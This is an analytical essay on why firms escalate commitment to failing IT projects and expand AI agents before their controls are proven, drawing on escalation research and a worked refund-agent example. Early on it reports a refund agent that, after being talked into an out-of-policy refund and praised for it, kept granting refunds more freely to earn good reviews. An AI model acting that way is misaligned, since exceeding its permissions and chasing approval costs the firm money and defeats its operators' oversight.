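# Escalation of commitment and the premature scaling of AI agent deployments

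## What does it mean to escalate commitment to an AI agent?

Escalation of commitment means continuing or enlarging a course of action despite evidence that it is failing. The management scholar Barry Staw described the pattern in 1976, and *Escalation of Commitment*, an encyclopedia entry by Kelly and Milkman, lists later findings of it among bankers who held on to bad loans and basketball teams that gave disappointing recruits too much playing time. IT projects are especially prone to it, and by one estimate 30 to 40 per cent of them escalate to some degree. AI agents are among the newest IT projects. An AI agent is software built on an AI model that carries out multi-step tasks by taking actions in other systems, such as sending messages, changing records or running code. An organisation escalates its commitment to an agent when it keeps the agent running, or gives it a larger role, even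 though the evidence favours reducing that role or stopping the agent.

An online shop might use such an agent for refunds. When a customer writes that a jacket arrived torn, the agent looks up the order, checks it against the shop's refund policy, sends the money back through the payment system and replies. A chatbot with no access to the payment system can misstate the policy but can't send money. Air Canada's chatbot, according to Fortune, described to customers a refund policy that did not exist. An agent that made the same mistake would also have sent the refunds.

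A control problem is evidence that an agent acts outside its permissions or instructions, or that its operator cannot see, explain or halt what it does. Amla (2026), an executive at the IT-services company Kyndryl, describes a customer who talked a company's refund agent into a refund that policy did not allow, then left a glowing public review. The agent, which had not been hacked, went on to grant refunds more freely, in effect seeking good reviews at the company's expense. Digital Today, a Korean technology outlet, carries a similar account from an IBM executive. Neither account names the company, and Kyndryl sells advice on governing AI, so the story is a useful illustration but weak evidence of how often such things happen.

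### How an agent grows

Firms usually start with a pilot, a limited trial with few users or tasks and close human attention. Production is routine use on real work, with real customers or live systems. The two can overlap. Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring Agents in Production*, surveyed people who build agents and found 86 systems in pilot or production. They called both groups "deployed agents" because many of these systems already served real users, from tens of people to over a million. A pilot can therefore have real customers, and it differs from production mostly in how closely people watch it. Even in this mixed group, 68 per cent of the agents took at most ten steps before a human intervened, and several teams said they had released their agents to their own employees first, where mistakes would do less harm.

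The shop can expand its refund agent in three ways. It can add users, such as by moving from 200 customers to all of them. It can add tasks, so that the agent also cancels subscriptions and changes delivery addresses. Or it can add permissions, by raising the largest refund the agent may pay from $50 to $500, or by dropping the rule that a clerk approves each payment. Premature scaling means doing any of these before there is evidence that controls work at the new scale.

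Giving an agent more users raises bills, and giving it new tasks takes engineers, so someone with a budget normally has to agree. Widening its permissions may take only a changed setting. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) reports that newer users of Claude Code, the company's programming agent, let it run without approving individual actions in roughly 20 per cent of sessions, while people who had used it for about 750 sessions did so in over 40 per cent. The agent's freedom had grown gradually through habit, but experienced users had not simply stopped paying attention, since they also interrupted it more often, in about 9 per cent of its turns against 5 per cent for new users.

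A supplier can also make the change. In August 2026, Anthropic announced in *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) that new sessions on several of its plans would replace most requests for human approval with an automated check. Customers could switch back, and in Anthropic's own tests the check blocked dangerous commands far more often than human reviewers did, so the change was not necessarily premature. Still, a firm's agent could act with fewer human approvals even though nobody at the firm had decided to spend anything.

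*READY or Not* (2026) describes a demanding way to test whether controls hold in a single workflow. Evaluators run the agent on representative cases, then choose the cheapest oversight policy (the rules for when a human steps in) that meets the firm's limits on reliability and risk. They then freeze that policy and test it together with the agent on cases they had kept aside. The result applies to that workflow under that policy. If the shop has tested its agent with a clerk approving every refund over $50, it has learned little about how the agent would perform without the clerk.

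### A worked example

Suppose the shop's owner has spent $3m building and piloting the refund agent, and during the pilot the agent has issued a small but steady number of refunds that policy forbids. Opening the agent to every customer would cost another $1m and bring $2.5m in benefits. It would also add $2m in expected incident losses, calculated by multiplying the cost of each possible incident by its probability and adding the results. The firm could instead keep the agent at pilot scale or stop the project.

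| Option ($m) | Further cost | Benefit | Expected incident losses | Net |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expand | 1.0 | 2.5 | 2.0 | −0.5 |
| Hold at pilot scale | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.1 | +0.1 |
| Stop | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Expand with a credible fix | 1.0 | 2.5 | 0.5 | +1.0 |

Without a fix, holding is the best option. The $3m is not in the table because it is a sunk cost, meaning money, time or effort already spent that no present choice can recover. Subtracting it from every option would bring expanding to −$3.5m, holding to −$2.9m and stopping to −$3m, so the ranking would not change.

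Sunk costs still influence people's decisions. *Top-Ten Behavioral Biases in Project Management* (Flyvbjerg, 2021) borrows an example from the economist Richard Thaler in which two friends have tickets to a distant basketball game and a snowstorm arrives. The more they paid for the tickets, the more likely they are to drive through the storm. People at the shop similarly want to earn back the $3m, and only expansion offers benefits anywhere near that size.

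A year without incidents would not show that expanding was wise, because a bad decision can turn out well by chance. Suppose the $2m of expected losses comes from a 40 per cent chance of a single $5m incident. Expansion then has a 60 per cent chance of leaving the firm $1.5m better off, so a manager who expands will look right more often than not. In the other 40 per cent of cases the firm loses $3.5m, so expanding still loses $0.5m on average.

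Now suppose the engineers add a limit inside the payment system that blocks any refund outside policy, cutting the expected losses of expansion from $2m to $0.5m. Expansion then nets $1m and beats the alternatives. The firm has still spent $3m and has the same record of bad refunds, but continuing is now reasonable persistence because the firm has grounds for a better forecast.

Expanding beats holding once the expected losses from expansion fall below $1.4m. If the fix either works as hoped or does nothing, expanding straight away beats holding only when the fix has more than a 40 per cent chance of working. Testing the fix in the pilot first is often better still. At a 60 per cent chance of success, expanding at once is worth $0.4m on average, while testing first and expanding only if the fix works is worth $0.64m, less the cost of the test and the delay. A supplier's assurance that its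 next model will behave better is very weak evidence for estimating the chance of success.

These sums count only the firm's own costs. When the agent wrongly denies a customer a refund, the customer also loses money, and the law moves part of that loss back to the firm. The UK's Competition and Markets Authority holds businesses responsible for an agent's actions as they are for an employee's. Its *Complying with consumer law when using AI agents* (2026) warns of fines of up to 10 per cent of worldwide turnover, and possibly compensation. Where customers bear their own losses, expansion may be profitable for the firm and still be wrong, but that is a different fault from escalation.

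### Persistence or escalation?

Definitions of escalation differ on how strongly the evidence must count against continuing. Barton, Duchon and Dunegan (1989), in *An Empirical Test of Staw and Ross's Prescriptions*, define it as continuing despite information suggesting that the course of action is failing. Kelly and Milkman keep the term for cases where objective evidence indicates that continuing is unwise, since putting more resources into a failing investment is often the best choice. The narrower definition suits agents better, because under the wider one the shop would be escalating even if it expanded with a working fix.

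A simple test is whether someone who had spent nothing would choose to expand given the same evidence. At the shop, that person would keep the agent at pilot scale before the fix and expand it afterwards.

Intel's managers asked themselves much the same question in 1985, when Japanese competitors had taken over the market for memory chips and Intel's annual profit had fallen from $198m to under $2m. Tedlow (2005) writes in *The education of Andy Grove* that Grove, then Intel's president, asked its chief executive, Gordon Moore, what a new boss would do if the board threw them both out. Moore answered at once that he would get the company out of memory chips. Grove suggested that they walk out of the door, come back and do it themselves. Even so, Grove found the decision hard to carry out, and one of his managers persuaded him to keep funding research on a product that both men knew Intel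 would not sell.

The newcomer has to inherit the firm's present position. The shop's $3m is gone, but the software works, the staff know how to run it and the contracts remain in force. All of these affect what each option will cost from now on, as does any cancellation fee. Past spending can also provide useful information. *Stochastic Model for Sunk Cost Bias* (2021), a theoretical paper on people who plan under uncertainty, cites work by McAfee and colleagues arguing that it can sometimes be rational to take sunk costs into account. A plausible case is an agent whose last three rounds of repair each halved the number of bad refunds, which is a reason to pay for a fourth. The newcomer would see that record too, so the test already allows for it.

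Barton and colleagues tested whether people escalate less when they did not make the original decision. They asked 123 employees with managerial experience at an international engineering firm to imagine running a division that had spent $60,000 of a $100,000 budget courting a client who would probably buy elsewhere. Half read that they had authorised the spending themselves, and half that a predecessor had. Spending the last $40,000 gave a 20 per cent chance of getting $100,000 back, an average return of $20,000, so someone who ignored the past spending would keep the money. The results supported the idea only under some conditions, so giving the decision to a newcomer does not guarantee a good one.

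### Ways back, and three hard cases

De-escalation is reducing commitment to a troubled project by ending, shrinking or redirecting it. In *Cutting Your Losses*, an MIT Sloan Management Review article on IT projects, Keil and Montealegre also include projects that change direction as well as those that managers cancel. Rollback is taking a live agent out of service or returning to an earlier arrangement, temporarily or permanently. Abandonment is an organisation's decision to stop building or using a system altogether. The Swedish payments company Klarna de-escalated without abandoning AI. Ivanova (2025) reported that it was recruiting people for customer service again after its reliance on AI had led to "lower quality".

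Some cases are hard to classify under these definitions. Suppose the shop opens its agent to every customer, nobody reviews the refunds, and policy breaches accumulate unseen. Digital Today reports a similar case at a beverage maker, whose AI system failed to recognise new holiday labels and kept ordering more production until there were hundreds of thousands of surplus units. The shop has scaled prematurely, because it never had evidence that its controls worked, but it has not escalated, because nobody there has seen evidence of the breaches. Once someone realises that the firm cannot see what its agent does, that is itself a control problem, and continuing anyway is escalation.

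Not knowing about an agent's mistakes does not always excuse a firm for expanding its use. Kelly and Milkman describe how people notice less of the evidence against a choice once they have committed to it, so a manager may miss an agent's bad refunds because the agent was that manager's idea. Or the support staff may know about the bad refunds while the person who approves the expansion does not. In that case, I would say the firm is escalating, though the manager is not doing so knowingly. The CMA expects someone with appropriate experience to regularly review a refund agent's exchanges with customers, so a British shop could hardly excuse itself by saying it hadn't checked.

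A firm might pause an agent after an incident and relaunch it unchanged two weeks later. This is a rollback, and a survey of rollbacks will count it, but it reduced the firm's commitment for only two weeks. If expanding was worth −$0.5m before the pause, it is still worth −$0.5m afterwards, so the relaunch is escalation on the same evidence. If the firm had instead used the pause to find and replace an outdated policy document that the agent was working from, the forecast would have changed even though the agent's code had not.

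The opposite error is stopping a sound agent. Suppose the shop has its working fix, but the board shuts the agent down after newspapers report one embarrassing refund. This is abandonment rather than de-escalation, because the project was no longer in trouble and a newcomer with the same evidence would have gone ahead. It costs the firm the $1m that expansion would have brought. Anthropic thinks milder caution is common. It reports a "deployment overhang", meaning that its models can handle more autonomy than they exercise in practice. But Anthropic earns more when customers use its agents more, and an agent that can finish a long task may still exceed its permissions along the way. Even so, a high rate of shutdowns would not by itself be a sign of good judgement. A firm that stopped every agent at the first bad refund would never escalate, but it would also have shut down the shop's pilot,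 which was making $0.1m.

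## Why do organisations keep failing IT projects going, and how often?

The $3m the shop had already spent on its refund agent should not have affected whether it expanded the agent. Since the 1970s, psychologists have tested how much such spending sways people anyway, mostly by asking them to allocate imaginary budgets.

Staw (1976), in *Knee-deep in the big muddy*, asked about 240 students to play a senior manager at a company with falling income. Half chose which of two divisions, consumer or industrial products, should get an extra $10m for development. The other half read that somebody else had chosen. Five years later in the story, the chosen division had done either better or worse than its rival, and the students had another $20m to divide between the two. Students who had picked a failing division themselves gave it about $13m on average, while the other three groups each gave the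 chosen division less than $10m on average. Staw concluded that people put more money into a losing choice when the choice was their own.

In one of the tests in *The Psychology of Sunk Cost* (Arkes and Blumer, 1985), customers at a theatre either paid the full $15 for a season ticket or got an unexpected discount of $2 or $7. Over the next six months, the full-price group went to about 4.1 plays each, and both discount groups went to about 3.3. Everybody had bought the same season of plays, so the full-price group presumably went more often because they had paid more.

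Arkes and Blumer also used questionnaires, one of which asked people to imagine running a company that had put $10m into a plane invisible to radar. With the project 90 per cent complete, a rival began selling a better plane. Of 48 people, 41 said they would spend the last 10 per cent anyway. Other people read a version with no earlier spending and were asked whether they would use their last $1m of research money to build the same inferior plane. Only 10 of 60 said they would. Arkes and Blumer put the difference down to a wish not to appear wasteful. They also found that people who had sunk money into a project gave it a better chance of success than people who hadn't. This is a problem for firms, which should be using forecasts of success to decide whether to continue.

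Garland (1990) retold the aeroplane story with different amounts already spent, and people became more willing to continue as the amount rose. Keil, Mann and Rai (2000), in *Why Software Projects Escalate*, point out that Garland and his colleagues did not control for personal responsibility. A project that has used 90 per cent of its budget also sounds 90 per cent finished, so people may continue because the end looks close rather than because of the money already spent. Conlon and Garland tried to separate these two influences in 1993 and found that nearness to completion mattered more. Keil and two other co-authors found the opposite in 1995. Keil, Mixon and colleagues (1994), in *Understanding Runaway Information Technology Projects*, ran sunk-cost experiments about IT projects in more than one culture and concluded that large sunk costs may lead people to escalate.

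### Do the results hold up?

Staw's finding about responsibility has not replicated well. Armstrong, Coviello and Safranek (1993), in *Escalation Bias*, gave 365 people decisions about advertising and product design and found little evidence of escalation in seven comparisons. Białek, Węgrzyn and Meyers (2021), in the *Economics and Business Review*, used a Polish translation of Staw's original story and analysed the answers of another 365 people. Those who had made the original choice gave the division about as much money as those who had not, and both groups reacted to bad news in the same way. Overall, people put more money into whichever division was doing well.

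There are some reasons not to treat that study as conclusive. Staw had asked the students who made the first choice to write a short justification of it, and Białek and colleagues dropped this step because they thought it would confuse the result. If escalation comes from a need to defend an earlier decision, writing the justification may help cause it. They also did not check that people understood the story, although they did remove anyone who finished suspiciously fast or slowly. However, their sample was 50% larger than Staw's, which gave them a good chance of detecting even a fairly small effect.

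Other attempts fall in between. Schultze and Schulz-Hardt got mixed results in 2022. *A Replication and Extension of Three Studies Investigating Escalation of Commitment* (2025), which was preregistered, meaning its analysis was fixed before data collection, reported partial support for Staw. *Escalating commitment to a failing course of action* (Martens and Orzen, 2021) rebuilt the test under the standard protocols of experimental economics. Subjects reacted differently to bad news when they had made the investment themselves and the news came with a financial loss. So responsibility may matter mainly when people have lost something by their own choice, which an imaginary budget can't reproduce very well.

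The evidence on sunk costs is somewhat better. In *Evaluating the Sunk Cost Effect* (Ronayne, Sgroi and Tuckwell, 2020), people worked to earn a lottery ticket and were then offered a better one in exchange. Most swapped, but 23 per cent kept the old ticket. People's tendency to overvalue what they already own explained only about a third of the effect. Białek and colleagues also cite a 2020 experiment by Negrini, Riedl and Wibral. In hypothetical stories, its participants were more likely to continue the more they had already invested, but when they made actual choices, they were less likely to.

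In a 2012 meta-analysis of the published research, Sleesman and three co-authors call escalation "one of the most robust and costly decision errors" in the study of organisations. That is hard to reconcile with the failed replications. A meta-analysis is only as good as the studies in it, and most escalation experiments have used hypothetical decisions. Journals have also tended to prefer positive findings, so pooled results may look stronger than they are. The experiments provide reasonable evidence that past spending sometimes sways some people, but they don't establish that the manager who started a project will reliably put more money into it.

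### Four explanations

Researchers have mostly explained escalation with four theories. These are often hard to tell apart in a single case, since all four predict that nobody stops a failing project, but they differ on who will escalate and what would help.

Staw explains escalation with self-justification theory. People want to believe they are competent, and they want others to believe it too. Stopping a project means admitting that starting it was a mistake, whereas more funding might still prove the decision right. If this is the main cause, the person who chose the project should keep supporting it, and a successor should find it easy to stop. The mixed replications count against a strong version of the theory, as does Barton and colleagues' conditional result from comparing people who had authorised a budget with people who had inherited it.

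Prospect theory, developed by the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky, predicts that people avoid risks when choosing between gains and seek them when choosing between losses. Suppose the shop could only write off its $3m or spend another $1m on a rescue with a 20 per cent chance of recovering the whole $4m. Compared with writing off the $3m now, the rescue has a 20 per cent chance of leaving the shop $3m better off and an 80 per cent chance of leaving it $1m worse off, so on average it loses $0.2m.

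An owner who counts from before the project began sees a certain loss of $3m from stopping, and an 80 per cent chance of losing $4m and a 20 per cent chance of losing nothing from attempting the rescue. In prospect theory, each extra dollar of loss hurts a little less than the one before. If the pain grew with the square root of the loss, stopping would hurt by √3, or about 1.73, and the rescue by 0.8 × √4, or 1.6, so the owner would choose the rescue. Whyte, who applied the theory to escalation in 1986, argued that personal responsibility might contribute but wasn't necessary. A new boss who inherits the project and its losses could make the same mistake, and the remedy would be to stop counting past losses.

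Agency theory, which is unrelated to AI agents, concerns people who act on someone else's behalf, such as a manager who runs a project for a funder. The manager knows more than the funder about how the project is going and may have a reputation at stake. If the project fails, the funder often can't tell whether the cause was bad luck or poor work, so a manager who reports failure risks being blamed even for bad luck. Continuing can therefore be sensible for the manager while it wastes the funder's money. In a 1993 laboratory experiment by Harrison and Harrell, subjects were more likely to continue a doubtful project when they believed that they had private information about its prospects and that stopping would damage their careers. If this theory is right, teaching managers about sunk costs will do little good, because they aren't making a mistake. Giving the funder an independent source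 of information, or making failure safer to report, should do more.

In approach-avoidance theory, a project continues as long as the forces pulling people towards the goal feel stronger than those pushing them away from it. One pulling force is how close the goal seems, which researchers call the completion effect. Under this effect, people should escalate most near the end, whatever they have spent so far. Software projects are especially prone to this because no one can see how much remains to be built. Programmers' estimates of finished work tend to climb steadily to about 90 per cent and then hardly move, and Keil and colleagues note that some teams report a project as 90 per cent complete for half its life. An AI agent that handles nine refunds in ten correctly may also seem nearly finished, even if most of the work is in getting the tenth right.

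### A survey of auditors

Laboratory results can't show how often escalation happens in real firms, so Keil, Mann and Rai ran what they describe as the first large field survey of escalation in software projects. They wrote to 2,231 American members of the Information Systems Audit and Control Association, who check how organisations build and run their computer systems. They chose auditors because an auditor's career rarely depends on a project's success, while project managers might be reluctant to discuss their own failures.

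A random 70 per cent of the auditors received a questionnaire about a troubled project that kept receiving money or time when they thought the organisation should have stopped or redirected it. The other 30 per cent received the same questions about a completed project that had gone so smoothly that they never thought anyone should stop it. Of the auditors surveyed, 579 (26 per cent) replied. They had 8.7 years of experience on average, 40 per cent worked in financial services, and most came from organisations with at least 1,000 employees.

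The researchers estimated how common escalation was from the answers of the 361 auditors who had at least three years' experience and had worked with at least five projects. On average, these auditors said that 1.92 of their last five projects had escalated, or 38 per cent. The average for all the projects in their careers was 30 per cent, and their guess for IT projects in general was 38 per cent. The 30 to 40 per cent figure comes from these answers. Keil and colleagues emphasise how closely the three answers agree, but the same people gave all three, so the agreement shows only that the auditors were consistent, and their estimates could still be wrong.

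The auditors counted a project as escalated if they judged that the organisation should have stopped or redirected it, so the estimate includes projects that needed a change of plan rather than cancellation. They also judged in hindsight, when it is easier to see that a project was doomed. Auditors may be sent to troubled projects more often than to healthy ones, which would push the figure up, but firms that employ such auditors may manage their projects better than most, which would push it down. Keil and colleagues raise both possibilities and can't say which effect is larger.

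Once escalation began, projects continued for an average of 21 months before the organisation ended or redirected them. Half continued for 15 months or more, and one for 21 years.

Only 23 per cent of the escalated projects ended as completed and successful, against 84 per cent of the smooth ones. More than 82 per cent of them went over budget, compared with 48 per cent of the smooth ones. Among the projects that overran, the average overrun was 156 per cent for escalated projects and 18 per cent for smooth ones. This comparison is weak evidence of how much harm escalation does. The auditors had picked one group because it was in trouble and the other because it wasn't, so the first group was bound to look worse. To measure the effect of continuing, the researchers would have needed troubled projects that organisations stopped promptly.

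### Which theory fits best?

The questionnaire also covered behaviour that each theory predicts, such as whether the main decision-maker had said "we have come too far to quit now". For each theory, Keil and colleagues built a statistical model that also included project size. They fitted each model to three-quarters of the projects and tested it on the remaining quarter. The table gives the results for those 80 or so projects.

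| Theory | What the auditor reported | Odds ratio | Escalated projects identified | Smooth projects identified |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Approach-avoidance | Talk of being nearly finished or too far in to quit | 21.3 | 72% | 81% |
| Agency | Manager hid or softened bad news | 7.3 | 68% | 60% |
| | Manager's interests differed from the organisation's | 3.7 | | |
| Prospect | Past spending given as a reason to continue | 4.2 | 83% | 38% |
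| Self-justification | Stopping would lose face | 3.6 | 87% | 43% |
| | Personal involvement and repeated support | 1.2 (not significant) | | |

An odds ratio compares the odds of escalation when a sign is present with the odds when it is absent. If a project without talk of being nearly finished had even odds of having escalated, a similar project with such talk would have odds of about 21 to 1. The estimate is imprecise, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from 8 to 54, but it is much larger than any of the other odds ratios. The completion model was also the only one to classify over 70 per cent of both kinds of project correctly in the new sample. The models for prospect theory and self-justification identified most of the escalated projects, but also labelled most smooth projects as escalated.

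The completion model classified about 75 per cent of projects correctly, but labelling every project "escalated" would have been right about 73 per cent of the time. Escalated projects made up that much of the sample because the researchers had sent out more questionnaires about escalation. The model's advantage is that it could also recognise smooth projects. In an ordinary firm, where perhaps 35 projects in 100 escalate, it would flag about 25 of those 35 and about 12 of the other 65, so roughly a third of its warnings would be false.

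The completion effect has a more serious problem. People say "we have come too far to quit" only when someone has suggested quitting, and the auditors had never thought of stopping the smooth projects. The answers could therefore have separated the two groups just because someone had raised the question of stopping. In that case, such talk would be a good marker of trouble but would not show that it keeps troubled projects going. The same objection applies to talk of past spending, which showed a much weaker effect, so the completion effect is probably at least partly real. The two were hard to separate, though, because the statement that there was "too much invested to quit" tracked the completion answers so closely that Keil and colleagues dropped it from their measure of sunk costs.

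The weak result for personal involvement is also easy to misread. Auditors couldn't observe a manager's need for self-justification, so the survey asked whether the manager had started the project and repeatedly supported it, which good managers also do for good projects. Keil and colleagues warn against concluding that the result disproves Staw's theory, and suggest that the four theories complement each other.

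### California's child-support system

In 1992 California's Department of Social Services began a statewide computer system for child support. Lockheed Martin had a $75.5m contract to develop it by September 1995. According to Keil and colleagues, the project soon suffered from cost overruns, a flawed procurement process and political struggles, but the state's Department of Information Technology carried on into 1997 as though nothing were wrong. That April a state assembly committee asked how bad a project had to get before the state's technology chief would consider ending it. He cancelled the child support project in November, more than two years after it was due. By then California had spent $100m directly, and estimates of the final cost ran as high as $345m.

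The case clearly fits what the auditors meant by escalation, but it doesn't show which theory is right. Officials may have been protecting themselves, reluctant to write off the money, or convinced that a working system was close. Somebody outside the project was asking the right question months before anyone acted on it.

The survey's estimate that 30 to 40 per cent of projects escalate is old. Preliminary results appeared in 1997, so it describes American projects of the early and mid-1990s. Later authors have mostly repeated it. Pan, Pan and Newman (2009), in *Managing Information Technology Project Escalation and De-Escalation*, cite the same research for their statement that at least 30 per cent of projects escalate. Newer figures usually measure overruns and cancellations rather than escalation. Desai and Chulkov (2009), in *Escalation Of Commitment In MIS Projects*, quote a 2004 report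 by the Standish Group, a research firm, which covered over 40,000 projects and found that 15 per cent had been cancelled and more than half had significant overruns. Keil and Mähring (2010), in *Is Your Project Turning into a Black Hole?*, report that over 40 per cent of IT projects run over and another 25 per cent are cancelled or produce a system that nobody uses.

Overruns and cancellations don't necessarily indicate escalation, however. Nearly half of the smooth projects in the auditors' survey went over budget, and many of the organisations that cancelled a project may have done so at the right time. The 1990s survey is therefore still the best estimate, though a rough one, of how often organisations carry on when they should have stopped or changed course. It covered no AI agents, and software teams now often release work in small pieces, which might make trouble easier to see. It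 is reasonable to assume that escalation is common in IT, but applying 30 or 40 per cent directly to AI agents would be a guess.

### When bad news doesn't arrive, or doesn't count

Funders can only react to trouble they know about. Researchers call it the mum effect when staff know of trouble and do not report it upwards, and the deaf effect when decision-makers hear of it and ignore or discount it. Keil and colleagues count both as escalation by the organisation. In their survey, which measured several elements of the mum effect, auditors reported that the main decision-maker had concealed negative information from top management in 39 per cent of the projects, distorted it in 44 per cent and put a positive spin on it in 54 per cent. In 40 per cent, the decision-maker worked in a place where "bad news gets you killed".

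These are auditors' impressions of other people's conduct, and some auditors may have inferred dishonesty from a project's failure. Still, silence makes sense under agency theory. At the refund shop, an engineer who reports a rising number of bad refunds may have to explain why the agent makes them, while one who says nothing may have left the company before anyone notices.

The deaf effect is harder to explain by self-interest alone, because the decision-maker has the information and may be answerable for the result. One example is the FBI's Virtual Case File, a project begun in 2001 to replace the bureau's paper files within three years. Keil and Mähring write that in 2004 the bureau removed an internal whistleblower who had tried to draw attention to the failing project, and then hired a consultant to review it. That March, before the review was finished, the bureau's director, Robert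 Mueller, told a congressional subcommittee that the FBI had corrected the problems and that he expected the last part by summer. The consultant's report in January 2005 described the software as "incomplete, inadequate and so poorly designed" that it was essentially unusable. The FBI cancelled the project after spending $170m.

Keil and Mähring follow another project in more detail, a new deposit system at a mid-sized European bank that they call EuroBank. The project manager brought bad news to several consecutive steering committee meetings, and after nine months the planned duration had grown from three years to six. The committee demanded better reports and replaced the manager. It treated each problem as a separate fault and never settled a disagreement about what kind of system the bank was building. Eighteen months into the project, it approved a plan that cost more than twice the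 original budget.

Later, when committee members openly doubted the project, they spent a full day discussing the alternatives. The bank's IT experts argued that past difficulties would not recur and that every other option was riskier, and at a follow-up meeting the committee voted unanimously to continue. Keil and Mähring call these stages drifting, treating symptoms and rationalising continuation. By the last stage, better reporting would hardly have helped, because the committee already knew most of what a report could contain. The experts had presented past failures as lessons that made future success more likely.

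The project lost momentum when the IT director, under pressure from the incoming chief executive to cut costs, proposed cancelling it. The new chief executive held a hearing, cut the system back to its essential functions and reorganised the team. EuroBank got a reliable deposit system, which was still running when Keil and Mähring wrote. Both men had reasons to want lower spending, and the chief executive was new, broadly as self-justification theory would lead us to expect. Other troubled projects, such as Denver airport's baggage system, also took a deliberate intervention to turn round. But Keil and Mähring developed their three stages from a project that had escalated, so the stages describe how escalation can unfold and can't show how many projects pass through drifting or patching and recover quietly.

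### When it makes sense to continue

If the committee had cancelled EuroBank's project at the first sign of trouble, the bank might never have had its system. Desai and Chulkov go further and doubt that so many IT projects could all involve errors of judgement. They argue that some of what researchers label escalation is sensible behaviour by firms that face real uncertainty. Their article contributes only this argument, since it pools no results and estimates no effects, despite having "A Meta-Analysis" in its subtitle.

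Part of that argument rests on real options, which are opportunities, but not obligations, to adjust a project later. A firm may continue a disappointing project for another three months because those months will show whether a difficult component works, or because the project could open up other uses. Ignoring this flexibility makes stopping look better than it is. The refund shop had such an option when it could test its engineers' fix in the pilot before deciding whether to expand.

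Desai and Chulkov also use bandit theory, which deals with choices among alternatives whose payoffs a person can learn only by trying them. Suppose a firm needs one system and has two candidates. One will certainly be worth $1m. The other has a 30 per cent chance of being worth $4m and is otherwise worthless. If the firm tries the risky one first and falls back on the safe one when it fails, the result is worth $1.9m on average, ignoring the cost of the trials. If it adopts the safe system first and stops there, it gets $1m. So the firm should start with the risky system, even though that system will fail seven times out of ten and an auditor who saw only the failures might think the firm had been stubborn.

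This is a fair criticism of the 30 to 40 per cent estimate, and it is hard to answer with the survey's own data. The auditors reported only cases where they thought continuing was wrong, but they may not have known what options the project gave the firm. The low success rate of the escalated projects doesn't refute the argument either, because a firm can reasonably accept a low chance of success if the possible gain is large enough, and the survey didn't measure the possible gains. The argument does explain why a firm might keep going for a while. It is less convincing as an explanation for an average of 21 months, and weaker still when managers conceal bad news, because the firm can't act on information that nobody passes on.

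An option to stop also has value only if the firm will use it. If the shop tests its fix, finds that it fails and expands anyway, the test has cost money and changed nothing. Anyone who defends continuing on these grounds should therefore be able to say what result would make them stop. Keil and colleagues recommend that managers define such conditions at the outset, and researchers have examined this idea in separate experiments.

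The quality of the feedback matters too. Hantula and DeNicolis Bragger (1999) gave people repeated chances to spend money on marketing a software product. At first some received clear feedback and others ambiguous feedback, and then everybody received bad news. People who had started with clear feedback did not escalate, whereas those who had started with ambiguous feedback put in more money. The experiment tested Bowen's (1987) idea that much apparent escalation is a reasonable response to ambiguous evidence. Ambiguity may excuse the early spending, but it is less clear that it excuses spending more once the news has turned bad.

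Pan, Pan and Newman suggest that senior managers or other interested parties can most easily step in and steer the decision when a project's state is ambiguous, so that the people working on it can neither accept nor reject it. Early results from an AI agent are often ambiguous in this way. A dozen bad refunds in a month might be a passing fault or the first sign of a pattern. A manager who keeps the agent at pilot scale for another month to find out isn't escalating. Opening it to all customers would also produce the information, but the agent's mistakes would affect many more of them.

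A firm that stops a project too early loses more than the project's benefits. Keil and colleagues warn that a firm determined never to escalate will also never learn to manage a project through trouble. In two experiments with innovation managers, Nickel, Schuhmacher and Kuester (2026) found that having persisted with a failing project affects a manager's next decision differently from having abandoned a promising one too soon. Whether a manager keeps funding an AI agent may therefore depend partly on which of these mistakes they made last time.

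## What pushes firms to expand agents before they can control them?

California's officials spent more than five years and $100m on their child-support system before cancelling it. An AI agent usually costs less to start and has no delivery date, so two of the pressures that keep failing IT projects going should be weaker. But expanding an agent costs a firm almost nothing, and the firm tends to see the savings long before the failures.

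### What carries over from older IT projects

Firms usually rent the model behind an agent and pay for what they use. He, Agarwal and colleagues (2026), in *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review*, studied a software company whose spending on the programming agent Claude Code rose from $42 to $856 per developer per month in nine months. A company can stop this spending at any time, so it may have little to write off if it abandons a single agent.

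Sunk costs probably matter more for a whole programme than for a single agent within it, because the sums are larger. BCG, a consultancy, found that companies planned to spend about 1.7 per cent of revenue on AI in 2026, and that chief executives had committed more than 30 per cent of that to agents. At those rates, a company with $500m in revenue would spend $8.5m on AI, including over $2.5m on agents.

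The completion effect should be weaker too, because an agent in service is never finished. This difference matters because talk of being nearly finished was the best marker of escalation in the auditors' survey. But a rollout plan can still create an end point, and a manager who has moved 80 per cent of customers onto an agent will probably want to move the rest.

The explanations based on careers and bad news apply to AI agents almost unchanged. In BCG's survey, 72 per cent of chief executives said they were their company's main decision-maker on AI, twice the share of a year earlier, and half thought their job depended on AI paying off. Among chief executives, 62 per cent were confident that it would, compared with 48 per cent of non-technical executives below the top level. BCG suggests that either people close to a decision feel better about change or chief executives have a blind spot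 about the work involved. The survey doesn't show which is right, but a chief executive with a blind spot and a job at stake is badly placed to hear about a faulty agent.

Firms also have fewer occasions to stop when expansion is cheap. EuroBank's steering committee could have refused each request for more money for its deposit system, though it never did. The refund shop can raise its agent's limit from $50 to $500 without asking anyone for money, so nobody may ever compare the agent's record with its costs.

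The timing of gains and losses makes this worse. Suppose the shop's agent, once open to every customer, saves $200,000 a month and has a 5 per cent chance each month of an incident costing $5m. On average it loses $50,000 a month. But after three months, the manager has an 86 per cent chance of having $600,000 in savings to show and no incident. The agent has a 54 per cent chance of getting through its first year without an incident, against 89 per cent for an agent with only a 1 per cent monthly chance of one. A year without incidents is therefore weak evidence of safety, though the manager can present it as a success.

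Staff cuts can make expanding the agent the least bad option. Suppose the shop had dismissed its refund clerks before its engineers found a fix, and replacing them would cost $0.7m. Holding the agent at pilot scale would then lose $0.6m instead of gaining $0.1m, and stopping would lose $0.7m instead of nothing. Expanding would lose $0.5m, so even a newcomer would choose it. The mistake was to dismiss the clerks before testing the controls. Telling the owner to ignore sunk costs would not help, because the cost of rehiring still lies ahead. Klarna faced this kind of cost when it went back to recruiting customer-service staff.

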